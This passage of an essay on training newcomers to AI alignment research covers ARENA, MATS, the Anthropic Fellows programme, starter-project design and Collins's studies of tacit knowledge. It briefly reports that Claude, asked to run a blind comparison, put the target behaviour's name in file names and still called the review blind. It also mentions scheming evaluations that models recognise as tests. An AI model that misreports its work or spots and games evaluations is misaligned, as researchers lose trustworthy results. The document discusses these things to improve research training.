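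ARENA covers this material in four weeks, so if the estimates are right, people learned more than twice as fast as they would have alone. But participants were guessing about something they hadn't tried, and assuming that they would have kept going. One of them thought the course helped mainly by providing "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than by speeding up learning.

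The evaluations week saved the least time. It also depends most on judgment, because people have to decide what a test should measure and whether its result means anything. Several participants thought the exercises gave less immediate feedback than those of earlier weeks, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one.

### What a self-rating can show

Participants in the 8.0 course nonetheless finished with a higher average rating for evaluations than for interpretability or reinforcement learning. Because a single score covers everything under "evaluations", they may well have learned to build an evaluation with confidence but still be unsure how to tell a good one from a bad one.

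Self-ratings are still useful for showing whether people feel ready to start a task, which matters because someone who feels lost may never try. They can also help an organiser find a week that isn't working. They count as evidence of learning, Kirkpatrick's second level, but they are weaker evidence than a test of what people can do.

People's standards also change as they learn, which distorts the comparison between their ratings before and after the course. Suppose a physicist who has read a few interpretability papers gives a self-rating of 5 on arrival. After a week among specialists, the physicist realises that the first rating should have been nearer 2, and now chooses 6. The survey shows a gain of one point, but by the physicist's new standard the gain was four. Psychologists call this a response shift. It can also inflate the measured gain, if someone underestimates themselves at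 first and then discovers that other people find the material hard too.

ARENA's participants may have used the scale differently. The 8.0 group came from a larger pool of applicants and included more people with doctorates or working towards them, yet it began with lower or equal ratings in every subject. ARENA suggests that doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn about AI safety, and doesn't think the group was weaker. If so, the averages don't show which group knew more.

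The wording of the question also matters. The 8.0 group's answers rose from 3.0 to 6.0 on a question about reinforcement learning in general, and from 3.3 to 7.9 on whether they could build one particular kind of agent that the course teaches. People probably agree more about what it means to build that agent than about what makes an expert, so changing standards should affect the second question less. The second question also covers exactly what the group had just practised.

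ARENA tried to check for these problems by asking participants at the end how accurately they had rated themselves at the start. In the 7.0 group, about equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low and about right. Most of the 8.0 group thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and two said too high. This suggests that the average gain isn't purely a product of changing standards. But the reported answers give only the direction of each person's error, not its size, so ARENA can't use them to correct the scores. It could estimate the size by asking participants at the end to rate their starting level again on the same ten-point scale. Those ratings would still rely on memory, though, and people who have just spent five weeks on a course have a reason to remember knowing less when they started.

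After the 8.0 course, 16 of 26 participants rated their ability to build a simple transformer from scratch ten out of ten. It would be better to test this by giving them an afternoon to build one, starting from an empty file. In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke planned to go further and assess final projects for depth of understanding, originality and whether others could replicate the results. The 2026 reports still rely mainly on surveys and have no comparison group.

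### ARENA as preparation for a job

Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had secured these jobs before the course began, so ARENA didn't get them hired, though it may have prepared them for the work. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA.

Eight members of the group came from safety work or fellowships, a category that includes independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme. ARENA doesn't report how many of these eight were also among the six.

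The 2025 course had a similar group. Eight people finished it with confirmed offers to start or continue full-time work, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, and most already had those offers when the course began. ARENA reports that they came largely because the material would help them do their jobs better. They got part of their onboarding before their first day, paid for by ARENA's funders instead of their employers.

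These people seem to have applied on their own initiative. ARENA's 2026 reports name no employer that sends its new staff on the course or assigns them the exercises. The documented uses of the materials are in other training programmes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used them to prepare a group of MATS fellows in 2023, and six of the 15 fellows rated them among their three most helpful resources. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a 12-person bootcamp in Finland that spent five weeks on ARENA's curriculum.

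MLAB is a clearer case of an employer training its own future staff. After the first course, Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and three teaching assistants. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* had also offered places to people with a track record in alignment who wanted to brush up on machine learning.

Few employers would want a new hire to be away for five weeks. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) tried a part-time version of ARENA's course in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks and covered about one day of ARENA's material each week, leaving out reinforcement learning. They spent the last three weeks on a project. The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. The course cost about A$900 per person, though volunteers did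 much of the organising and the venues were free.

On average, those who finished gave themselves only a 41.8% chance of completing the curriculum alone. Each had also paid an A$150 deposit, refundable only if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. TARA reports that three participants found part-time AI safety work directly through their projects, and another accepted a place on a research programme. The organisers changed the pairs every week so that people would meet more of the group. Some participants felt that differences in skill held them back, a problem that ARENA's matching might reduce.

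An employer could use a similar schedule or assign only the exercises a new hire needs. The alignment-science sets don't depend on one another, so an engineer who already trains language models could skip the introductory weeks. A physicist with little machine-learning experience would probably benefit from all of them.

It is less clear how much of the code a new hire should write by hand, now that AI agents can write most of it. ARENA used to advise people to do the exercises without an AI coding assistant, but it has softened that advice, and participants in the 8.0 course asked for lessons on working with coding agents. Someone who has calculated a steering vector themselves is more likely to notice when an agent gets it wrong. But people might learn as much by checking an agent's code, and an employer could test this by planting a few errors in the code and seeing who catches them.

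## Mentored projects and apprenticeship: the MATS fellowship

In a mentored project, newcomers do real research and make many of the decisions that ARENA makes for its learners, with an experienced researcher to object when they choose badly. The best-documented programme of this kind in alignment is MATS, which asked its fellows to take BlueDot's course before they started.

### How MATS works in 2026

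The summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The mentors work at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and most supervise fellows alongside their jobs. Fellows do research full-time for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. It cut the autumn cohort to ten weeks when it moved to three cohorts a year, but the next cohort, in January 2027, goes back to twelve.

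Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks the project, helps when it gets stuck and coordinates with the mentor. After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors told MATS that research management had gained them a median of four productive hours.

Halfway through, fellows write a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium. They can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and a mentor, and MATS accepts more than 80% of those who apply.

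Mentors set most of the rules for their own groups, which MATS calls streams. A fellow may therefore get a lot of practice in choosing a question, or almost none:

| Stream | Who chooses the project | Regular contact |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors set the direction, and fellows decide how to pursue it | One hour a week |
| AI control | The mentor proposes several projects, and fellows can suggest others | One hour a week, plus messages |
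| "Megastream" (Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and others) | Dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before ranking them | A weekly project meeting |
| Agent foundations | Mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week | One hour alone and two in a group each week |

In the megastream, whoever pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and takes the lead on its most important decisions. A fellow can learn to compare other people's ideas, which is part of research taste, but gets less practice coming up with their own.

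### One fellow's twelve weeks

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* is an unusually frank account by a fellow who attended from January to March 2026. The fellow had no formal research experience and had never used a GPU, the kind of chip used to run large models. The mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who lead the Team Shard stream. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, they offer more than two hours of individual meetings a week, at least twice the programme's minimum.

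Team Shard spent about five of the twelve weeks looking for a project. Fellows ran small experiments to see which ideas were worth pursuing, and the mentors encouraged them to follow up their own. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams spent two weeks or less choosing a project. The mentors' first important judgment was therefore that finding a good question was worth nearly half the available time.

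Others at MATS also helped with the choice. Over dinner, they told the fellow that researchers elsewhere were already working on two promising ideas. Someone working alone would have found this out only when the papers appeared.

The week then centred on Thursday morning, when the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present their results and plan the next experiments with the mentors. The mentors' judgment mattered most in these meetings. They could explain why an experiment had failed to answer its question, and sometimes the fellow realised that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start". They also kept pushing the pair to move faster and be more ambitious. The mentors were usually busy between meetings, so the fellow learned to reply to their messages at once.

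Claude wrote most of the code, and the fellow had to judge whether to believe its results. The fellow sometimes asked Claude to have other AI agents compare two datasets without knowing which behaviour one of them was supposed to show. Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. The fellow also tried to supervise four experiments at once and found serious logical flaws in all of them, but could manage two at a time. Mentors can't catch every mistake like these in a weekly meeting, so fellows have to learn to look for them themselves.

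According to MATS (2026), several teams gave talks based on their research plans, and every fellow contributed to a poster session on 28 March. Mentors can help a good deal with the write-up if they see it early. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, recommends asking for comments on a bullet-point outline, while it is still easy to change what the paper claims. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes a nine-week fellowship at another programme. The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question, and also sent short outlines to outside experts and took their comments back to the mentor.

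Mentors may even influence whether a result is published. In an early MATS cohort, a mentor asked a fellow not to publish a finding because it might help people make models more capable. The fellow thought the danger was smaller than the mentor did, but agreed.

The Team Shard fellow estimated that most fellows in the winter cohort worked 10 to 12 hours a day, and some mentors seemed to work as intensely. A reader of the account worried that people who work this much may find it hard to ask whether their project is a good one. That seems right, and it is a reason to set aside regular time to ask, as Team Shard did every Thursday.

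### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs a similar programme. Fellows spend four months on an empirical project and try to produce something public, usually a paper. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. Their published work includes *TASTE*, which used comparisons of research proposals to test models' judgment.

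More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic. In a January 2026 advertisement, Anthropic said that over 80% produced papers and over 40% received job offers. Those figures may be higher because some papers are never published and some people turn down offers, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that results got worse.

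For fellows the company later hires, the programme works as a long job interview. They start work already knowing some colleagues and what their mentor will accept as evidence. But according to the January advertisement, fellows would mainly use open models and public interfaces, so those who join the company probably still have to learn its internal code. Because the programme is selective, the hiring figures don't show how much the mentoring contributed.

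Little is known about how laboratories train employees who didn't come through a fellowship. No laboratory employee seems to have published a first-hand account of doing a starter project or of working alongside an assigned colleague during the first weeks, though laboratories may well use both. A team that wants to copy the laboratories has to rely on the fellowships' example and on advice that individual researchers have published.

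### From short exercises to longer projects

Nanda's advice to people entering interpretability, which he last revised in September 2025, sets out a progression that a team could adapt. Newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, including some of ARENA's exercises. They then spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and at the end of each they drop the project unless it is going very well, in which case it becomes a longer project.

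Nanda thinks newcomers shouldn't worry much about choosing good questions at first. People learn fastest where they get feedback fastest, he argues, so newcomers should start by running and interpreting experiments, and borrow the question from a paper or a mentor. For example, a newcomer could take the finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request, and test it on another model with the same data. Applying the method to a different behaviour would be harder, because the newcomer would have to build a new dataset and decide what belongs in it.

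After each small project, newcomers spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what went wrong and what they would do differently. Nanda also warns them not to get attached to their first project, since they probably chose it badly. Dropping a first project is easier for someone studying alone than for a new employee, who may feel that it looks like failure. A manager could help by saying at the start that the project will end after two weeks unless they both want to continue.

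Experienced engineers can probably skip the month of basics, but not the small projects, because these let them be wrong about a research question several times in a month.

### Designing a starter project

Nobody has published a comparison of kinds of starter project, so advice on designing one has to rely on accounts like these. A sensible starter project has a known baseline, produces a result within days, answers a question for somebody who needs the answer, and leaves one important decision to the newcomer.

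Suppose a team has a deception detector that catches 85% of an older model's lies and wrongly flags 5% of its honest answers. A colleague must decide next Friday whether to use it in an audit of a newer model. The newcomer's task is to find out whether the detector still works on the newer model.

The newcomer first reproduces the result on the older model. If the detector catches only 60% of the lies this time, something is wrong with the newcomer's set-up, and it is too early to draw conclusions about the newer model. Without this baseline, someone new to the code could spend a week trying to explain a result caused by a bug.

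The deadline keeps the project small enough to finish, and the colleague gives the newcomer a reason to care what the number means. Code written for an exercise only has to pass its tests, but here the colleague will ask on Friday whether the detector would catch the kind of lie the audit is meant to find. If the newcomer has measured something else, that question will expose the mistake.

The mentor leaves the newcomer to decide which false answers to test the detector on. The newcomer could fine-tune the newer model to give Alice wrong answers, take lies from role-play, or look for cases where the model knows the truth but stands to gain if the user believes something else. The first two take less work, but they have the weaknesses that Smith and colleagues described. The mentor shouldn't mention these weaknesses until the newcomer has written down a choice and the reason for it. If the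 mentor thinks the choice is bad, an hour's discussion at that point saves most of the week. The mentor could also let the newcomer run a quick version first and discover the problem in the results.

The mentor decides the rest, including the models, code and scoring method. If the newcomer had to decide all of these, a poor result could have many causes, and the newcomer would learn little from it. In the next project, the mentor can leave two decisions to the newcomer.

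In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe nearly the opposite experience. In an early MATS cohort, they spent the first week choosing a project and settled on finding a general method for making intuitive concepts, such as roundness, precise. They hoped the method would then work for concepts that matter in alignment, such as agency. The project had no baseline and left almost everything open, and the title of their review, written after three weeks, suggests they thought they had chosen badly. Unlike fellows on the cybersecurity stream, they got practice in choosing a project, but it is hard to learn from a choice when success might take years to recognise.

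The design also has to suit the person. A physicist who is slow at programming might need to pair with a colleague on the code to reach the interesting decision before the week is over. An experienced engineer may finish the code in a morning with AI agents, and should spend the time saved reading the model's answers.

### What 23 employers and funders told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Even those with money to hire couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality drops. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, which makes it harder for anyone to get the experience they need to become independent.

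Employers trusted evidence from people who had worked closely with a candidate more than credentials or interviews, and often more than publications. This helps explain why a fellowship can lead to a job even if the fellow's paper is unremarkable.

Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. Three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. The Team Shard account helps explain why. If mentors end bad experiments every Thursday, the finished paper reflects their judgment as well as the fellow's, and an employer who reads it can't separate the two.

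Some employers wanted to observe people for longer, while others suggested four-week trials so that they could screen four or five times as many people. Four weeks may be enough to see whether somebody works well with a team, but employers would see even less of the person's independent judgment than they do in three months. Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references are positive about nearly everyone.

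The leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting safety measures into their products. They mostly give the product work to their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. People can't learn this work outside the company, because only the company can test whether a safety measure conflicts with the other constraints on its product. A starter project for these engineers should probably leave open a question about the threat model, since they will need little help with the code.

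AI agents are raising the standard for everyone. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed, but juniors often accept it. The organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors who mainly carry out technical work. Most of the technical organisations expect people who can create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, a programme that trains people to run experiments quickly is preparing them for jobs that will become scarcer.

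Teichman's report summarises impressions and, for most of these views, gives no count of how many people held them. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it seeks funding on the grounds that mentoring is scarce and valuable. The findings unfavourable to MATS are therefore more convincing, especially that its usual programme is often too short to show whether someone is independent and that it can't prepare people for much of the work inside laboratories.

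### What alumni credit

Participants in one recent cohort rated the programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, which shows only that they liked it. Of the alumni who graduated before 2026, 75% now work in AI safety or security, though many might have done so anyway. When MATS asked fellows how they might otherwise have spent the winter of 2023–24, 24% said they could have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they could have done it with a mentor.

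In a 2024 survey of early cohorts, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those who chose "possibly" may have been very unsure, and only 72 people, 46% of those cohorts, answered the survey.

A later survey asked what MATS had done for people, but its results come from a source of uncertain standing. They appear on an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyses what look like internal records, including mentors' ratings of fellows. MATS doesn't seem to have acknowledged the site publicly. The site's page on alumni describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, and tabulates what they credited:

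| What MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS's staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The page's own summary contradicts this. It lists connections and résumés first and says that alumni named skill less often, but skill narrowly leads the table. The summary makes more sense if it combines résumés, connections and references, which together got 75 mentions against 32 for skill. However, the 126 answers outnumber the respondents, so some people must have chosen more than one, and the 75 mentions may come from fewer than 75 people.

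Another table on the page lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier AI laboratories, which is very hard to believe. The counts in the table above may still be right, but MATS needs to confirm them before anyone relies on them.

Even if they are right, they can't show whether MATS improves taste. "Research or technical skill" could mean choosing better experiments or running more of them at once. People may also fail to notice that they have stopped proposing weak experiments, though they tend to notice when a reference gets them an interview.

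### The case for apprenticeship and its costs

The best argument for apprenticeship is that it gives newcomers criticism of their decisions while they can still change them. None of the courses described so far does this for more than a few weeks. A mentor can also notice that a newcomer lacks a skill the newcomer has never heard of. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A former fellow quoted in Turner and Cloud's *Team Shard* reported learning to form opinions about alignment, turn them into hypotheses and test them. Those skills are close to what a laboratory wants, but the fellow's account comes from a page meant to attract applicants.

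Apprenticeship can also produce more mentors. Cloud was a fellow on Team Shard in the summer of 2024 and co-mentored the team in the next round. The field is short of mentors, so a programme that trains a few each year may be more valuable than one would judge from its papers.

The main drawback of mentoring is the time it takes from senior researchers. A researcher who meets with three newcomers for two hours each per week spends 15% of a 40-hour week in meetings, not counting time spent reading their results. The researcher could instead use those hours to run their own experiments or supervise more AI agents. A team can reduce the load by having a research manager or a recent hire handle practical problems, so the senior researcher can focus on decisions that need research taste.

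Mentors also vary greatly in quality. Nanda warns that many aren't great researchers and that some have poor research taste. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned an advisory board to help select mentors. MATS fellows can at least apply to the streams they prefer, while a new employee usually gets whichever colleague has time.

Even good mentors pass on their mistakes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team gave up its ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to problems where it could test whether its methods were useful. He now counts some of his own earlier work among the field's fads, so a fellow who had simply copied his taste a few years ago would have learned to value projects he no longer recommends.

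A mentor can also do too much. Arthur Conmy, who runs a stream on interpretability, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. Having the mentor steer produces good papers, but the fellow may finish with much better technique and little practice in steering. Fellows can also miss the larger purpose of the work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has complained that half the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He was giving an impression, though a person who attended two cohorts thought there was some truth in it.

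A laboratory has an advantage here because its newcomers stay after the first three months. It can give them a second mentor from another team, who is less likely to share the first mentor's assumptions, and can ask the newcomers to explain how each project relates to a threat model. The first mentor can then gradually step back and let a newcomer who has done well under close supervision choose the next question and decide when to stop. If the mentor writes down a private prediction before each of those decisions, the two of them can later compare it with the newcomer's choice and the project's outcome.

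## What written instructions leave out: the laser that could not be built from papers

Mentoring takes so much of senior researchers' time that a team may want to give newcomers a written account of what its mentors know instead. The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when trained physicists try to learn a technique from written instructions. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins was looking for a master's thesis topic in 1970, wandered around the laboratories at the University of Essex, and ended up writing about a group trying to copy a new type of laser.

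### The TEA laser

A gas laser can produce more power at higher gas pressure, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that avoided this at atmospheric pressure by sending the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to build up. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

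Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to build one in the summer of 1971. Two were government laboratories and five were university physics departments. Collins interviewed people at all seven and later at five laboratories in North America.

Most of the British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in New Scientist in January 1970. A journal article with more detail came out that June, followed by preprints, internal reports and a growing number of papers. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded.

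The laboratories that built a working laser learned how by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Of the 12 main transfers of knowledge that Collins traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a longer period. After a single visit, people often went home, built a laser that failed, and then called or visited again. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a TEA laser, and both attempts failed.

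Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. A Canadian physicist noticed this only because of earlier experience. Another laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them with the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossibly difficult. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

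The universities rarely talked to each other, mainly because they saw each other as competitors. Nobody refused a visit outright, but some physicists answered questions without volunteering anything. One described this as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The main British source of information was a government defence laboratory, which was far enough ahead to have little to fear from the universities.

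The papers' authors chose to leave out some of the missing information, which weakens the study as evidence about the limits of writing. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American group set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed its plans for the electrodes after the call. Collins's paper came out before the result of the group's attempt was known.

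Collins also admits that the case probably suited the argument unusually well, because the field was too new for physicists to have learned its tricks as students. Collins found the laboratories mostly by asking each one for the names of others, a method that could have missed a group that had succeeded alone. But a questionnaire to every British physics department, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no such group.

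### The quality of sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a case with less secrecy and much more contact. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

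A vibration falls to half its size in *Q* ln 2 / (π*f*) seconds, where *f* is the number of vibrations per second. At the 40,000 per second typical of these crystals, that is about 37 minutes for a *Q* of 400 million and less than five minutes for 50 million. Collins gives ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he read *Q* as a number of seconds. Friction anywhere in the apparatus makes the vibration fade sooner, so a clumsy experimenter will measure too low a *Q*.

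In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q in either week. The Glasgow team spent another three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and measured a Q no higher than 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and told them that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian results because they had seen how carefully he worked. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week with about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the team later repeated this at Stanford without any Russians present.

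The Glasgow physicists had picked up several habits. They hung the crystal from a much shorter thread and swapped steel piano wire for fine Chinese silk. For trial runs, they spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, which let them try more arrangements. They also learned to grease the thread, either with lard or with skin oil, by running it behind an ear. Some people's oil worked better than others', so the lab notebook recorded whose grease was on each thread.

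Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, mentions the importance of a fatty film such as pork fat. It also includes a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take as a simplified drawing. Readers couldn't learn from the book how much grease to use, or that the length of the thread in the drawing mattered. The Glasgow team's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. Before the visits, the team might have accepted a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days.

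### Polanyi's cyclist and Collins's five kinds of knowledge

The idea behind both studies comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and gave the example of riding a bicycle. To stay upright at a given angle of lean, a rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the required curve a quarter as sharp. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner much. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, explains that a rule guides action only once people can follow it without thinking, and that the bicycle rule leaves out many other things a rider has to deal with.

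People do teach skills by giving instructions, but Polanyi argues that the instructions work only if pupils make an intelligent effort to carry them out, and so discover for themselves something the teacher couldn't tell them. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to practise with patients before they can recognise it. The same is probably true of learning to recognise deception in a model's answers.

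Collins uses "tacit knowledge" more broadly, for anything that scientists can pass on in person but can't, or don't, pass on in words or diagrams. For the sapphire study, Collins divided it into five kinds, which also fit the laser:

| Kind of knowledge | Why the learner doesn't get it from the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Details that laser builders didn't volunteer |
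| Overlooked | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | The very short thread |
| Only showable | Words and pictures can't convey it | The right amount of grease |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | The transformer's inductance |
| Not understood | Nobody can explain how people do it | Speaking one's native language |

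The last kind is the most disputed, because people disagree about whether science can ever explain such abilities. Collins found no sign that this kind of knowledge had to pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because both teams already shared a general way of doing science.

### Whether a curriculum can produce a researcher

The argument against written curricula is that skilled research depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire mainly through contact with others who have it. A written curriculum provides no such contact, so by this argument it can't produce a skilled researcher.

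The laser and sapphire studies support the first premise for experimental technique. They are weaker evidence about research taste, because everyone involved was copying a known result and knew what success would look like. Polanyi does address discovery in *Logic of Tacit Inference*, where he argues that explicit rules can't lead scientists to it, since science often succeeds by breaking accepted rules. This is plausible, but it is a philosophical argument rather than a finding about how researchers learn.

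A task also requires less tacit knowledge over time. As scientists understand a technique better, they can explain more of it, and manufacturers may build it into a product. Two or three companies were selling TEA lasers by 1974, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

The second premise is weaker, because people can also learn from their own trial and error. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported independently reproducing the Russian sapphire result, using tungsten wire. The Canadians who built the first TEA laser had nobody to copy. Contact helped the Glasgow team partly by giving it the confidence to continue after months of failure, and a newcomer might get some of that confidence from a reliable written account of how long an experiment took.

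More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, had AI agents write working code for 40 recent machine-learning papers. The agents could study code from related papers, run and correct their own attempts, and use lessons that the system had collected from other reproductions. Their code's performance differed from that of the official code by 10% on average, compared with 35% for the best earlier system. Without feedback from running the code, the gap rose to about 50% in the two fields for which this test was reported. The agents therefore recovered much of what the papers left out without talking to the authors. But they could check their progress against published results, which a newcomer designing a new experiment on deception cannot do.

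Alignment researchers can also share far more than laser builders could. Someone who downloads an open model along with the code and logs of an experiment has something closer to the laser than to a paper about it. They can change a setting and find out within minutes or hours whether it matters, while the group with the difficult electrodes lost months. The UK AI Security Institute also maintains Inspect, a free library of tools for testing models, so newcomers don't have to build their own. But a reader can't tell from the code whether its author chose a setting carefully or copied it from an old project, or which experiments the author decided not to run.

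Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. If people learn tacit knowledge *mainly* through contact, some may still learn enough without contact. A written curriculum can also include practice, as ARENA's exercises do. The studies support the narrower claim that reading alone rarely makes someone good at a new and difficult technique. Collins's physicists were already trained researchers, and a person new to research would presumably need more help. But laboratories that already had relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits, so a good course could reduce the time a newcomer needs from a mentor.

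### What an alignment team can write down

Concealed knowledge is the easiest to record. *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* advises most evaluators not to spend much time improving the software that turns a model into an agent, partly because AI companies probably have better agents internally. An outsider who tests a model with public tools may therefore underestimate what it can do. Inside a company, a colleague can show the new hire the better tools. Failed projects are another example, since they rarely appear in papers. A team could keep a page on each, recording what people expected, what happened and why they stopped.

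These accounts should include how hard the work was. Collins suggests that scientists report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. In his imaginary example, it took 165 runs over 17 months at first and now takes about seven runs for each new sample. A newcomer who knows this has a reason to keep going after ten failures. Scientists tend to leave such figures out because, under current conventions, admitting difficulty looks like weakness. Team leaders could make admitting it easier by writing up their own failures first.

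Overlooked knowledge is harder to record because the expert has to guess what a newcomer doesn't know. For example, a researcher might write that AI agents compared two datasets "blind", without adding that someone should check the file names. The MATS fellow whose agent put the answer in the file name had to discover this problem on their own. A decision log can help if people record each choice when they make it, along with the options they rejected. An entry on the Alice experiment might read: "Rejected because the model may only be repeating a habit from fine-tuning. Reconsider if we can show that its answers depend on what the user believes."

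The best example of knowledge that people may have to show each other comes from Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024). Apollo tests AI models for scheming. Its staff think it is very important for evaluators to get a "feeling for the model", meaning a sense of how models usually react to different prompts, what they are good and bad at, and how to get them to produce a particular kind of text. The staff often found this feeling hard to formalize or to pass on to people with a different level of experience.

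Part of this is easier to show on paper than the right amount of grease, because a model's answers are already text. A senior researcher could collect 20 conversations and mark the line in each where the model seems to be playing a role or to suspect a test. Newcomers could mark their own copies first, then compare. This would teach them to recognise such signs, but they would need to spend time with the model to predict how it will react to a prompt nobody has tried. Apollo Research says that much of the feeling comes from playing around with models. It also says that people can do good work entirely without a mentor, though mentorship makes success more likely. The feeling may depend more on practice than on contact with a mentor, and newcomers will have to update it whenever a new model comes out.

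Experts can't write down knowledge they don't know they have. People who write tests for scheming have habits they don't recognise. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily recognised Apollo's test scenarios as tests, and that editing the scenarios helped only modestly because the clues were deep in their style and structure. The test writers presumably didn't include those clues on purpose. A newcomer who imitated them would probably produce the same clues, and someone with a talent for realistic scenarios might be unable to explain what they do differently.

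Newcomers have an advantage in noticing what written instructions leave out. Collins compares the problem to anthropology, where people can't describe what they take for granted, but an outsider may notice it at once. A team could ask new hires to write down everything that surprises them in their first month, and use the notes to improve its guide. It could also have a newcomer repeat an old experiment from the written instructions while its author watches without helping. Wherever the newcomer gets stuck or does something unexpected, the author learns what the instructions left out.

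Newcomers may also have to learn a group's shared standards. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins came to see much tacit knowledge as belonging to a community rather than to individuals. An engineer who joins an alignment team already knows its programming language, but may not know when colleagues would call a test scenario contrived or a result worth following up. A glossary can define "contrived", but newcomers probably need to hear colleagues disagree about real cases before they can use the word as the team does.

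Patience is also hard to learn from a document. The Glasgow physicists could have read that they should keep adjusting the clamp, but they needed to see how long Checkhov would persist before he trusted a measurement. An alignment team could have each newcomer spend a week beside an experienced colleague on an experiment that isn't working yet. The newcomer would see when the colleague keeps going, suspects a bug or gives up.

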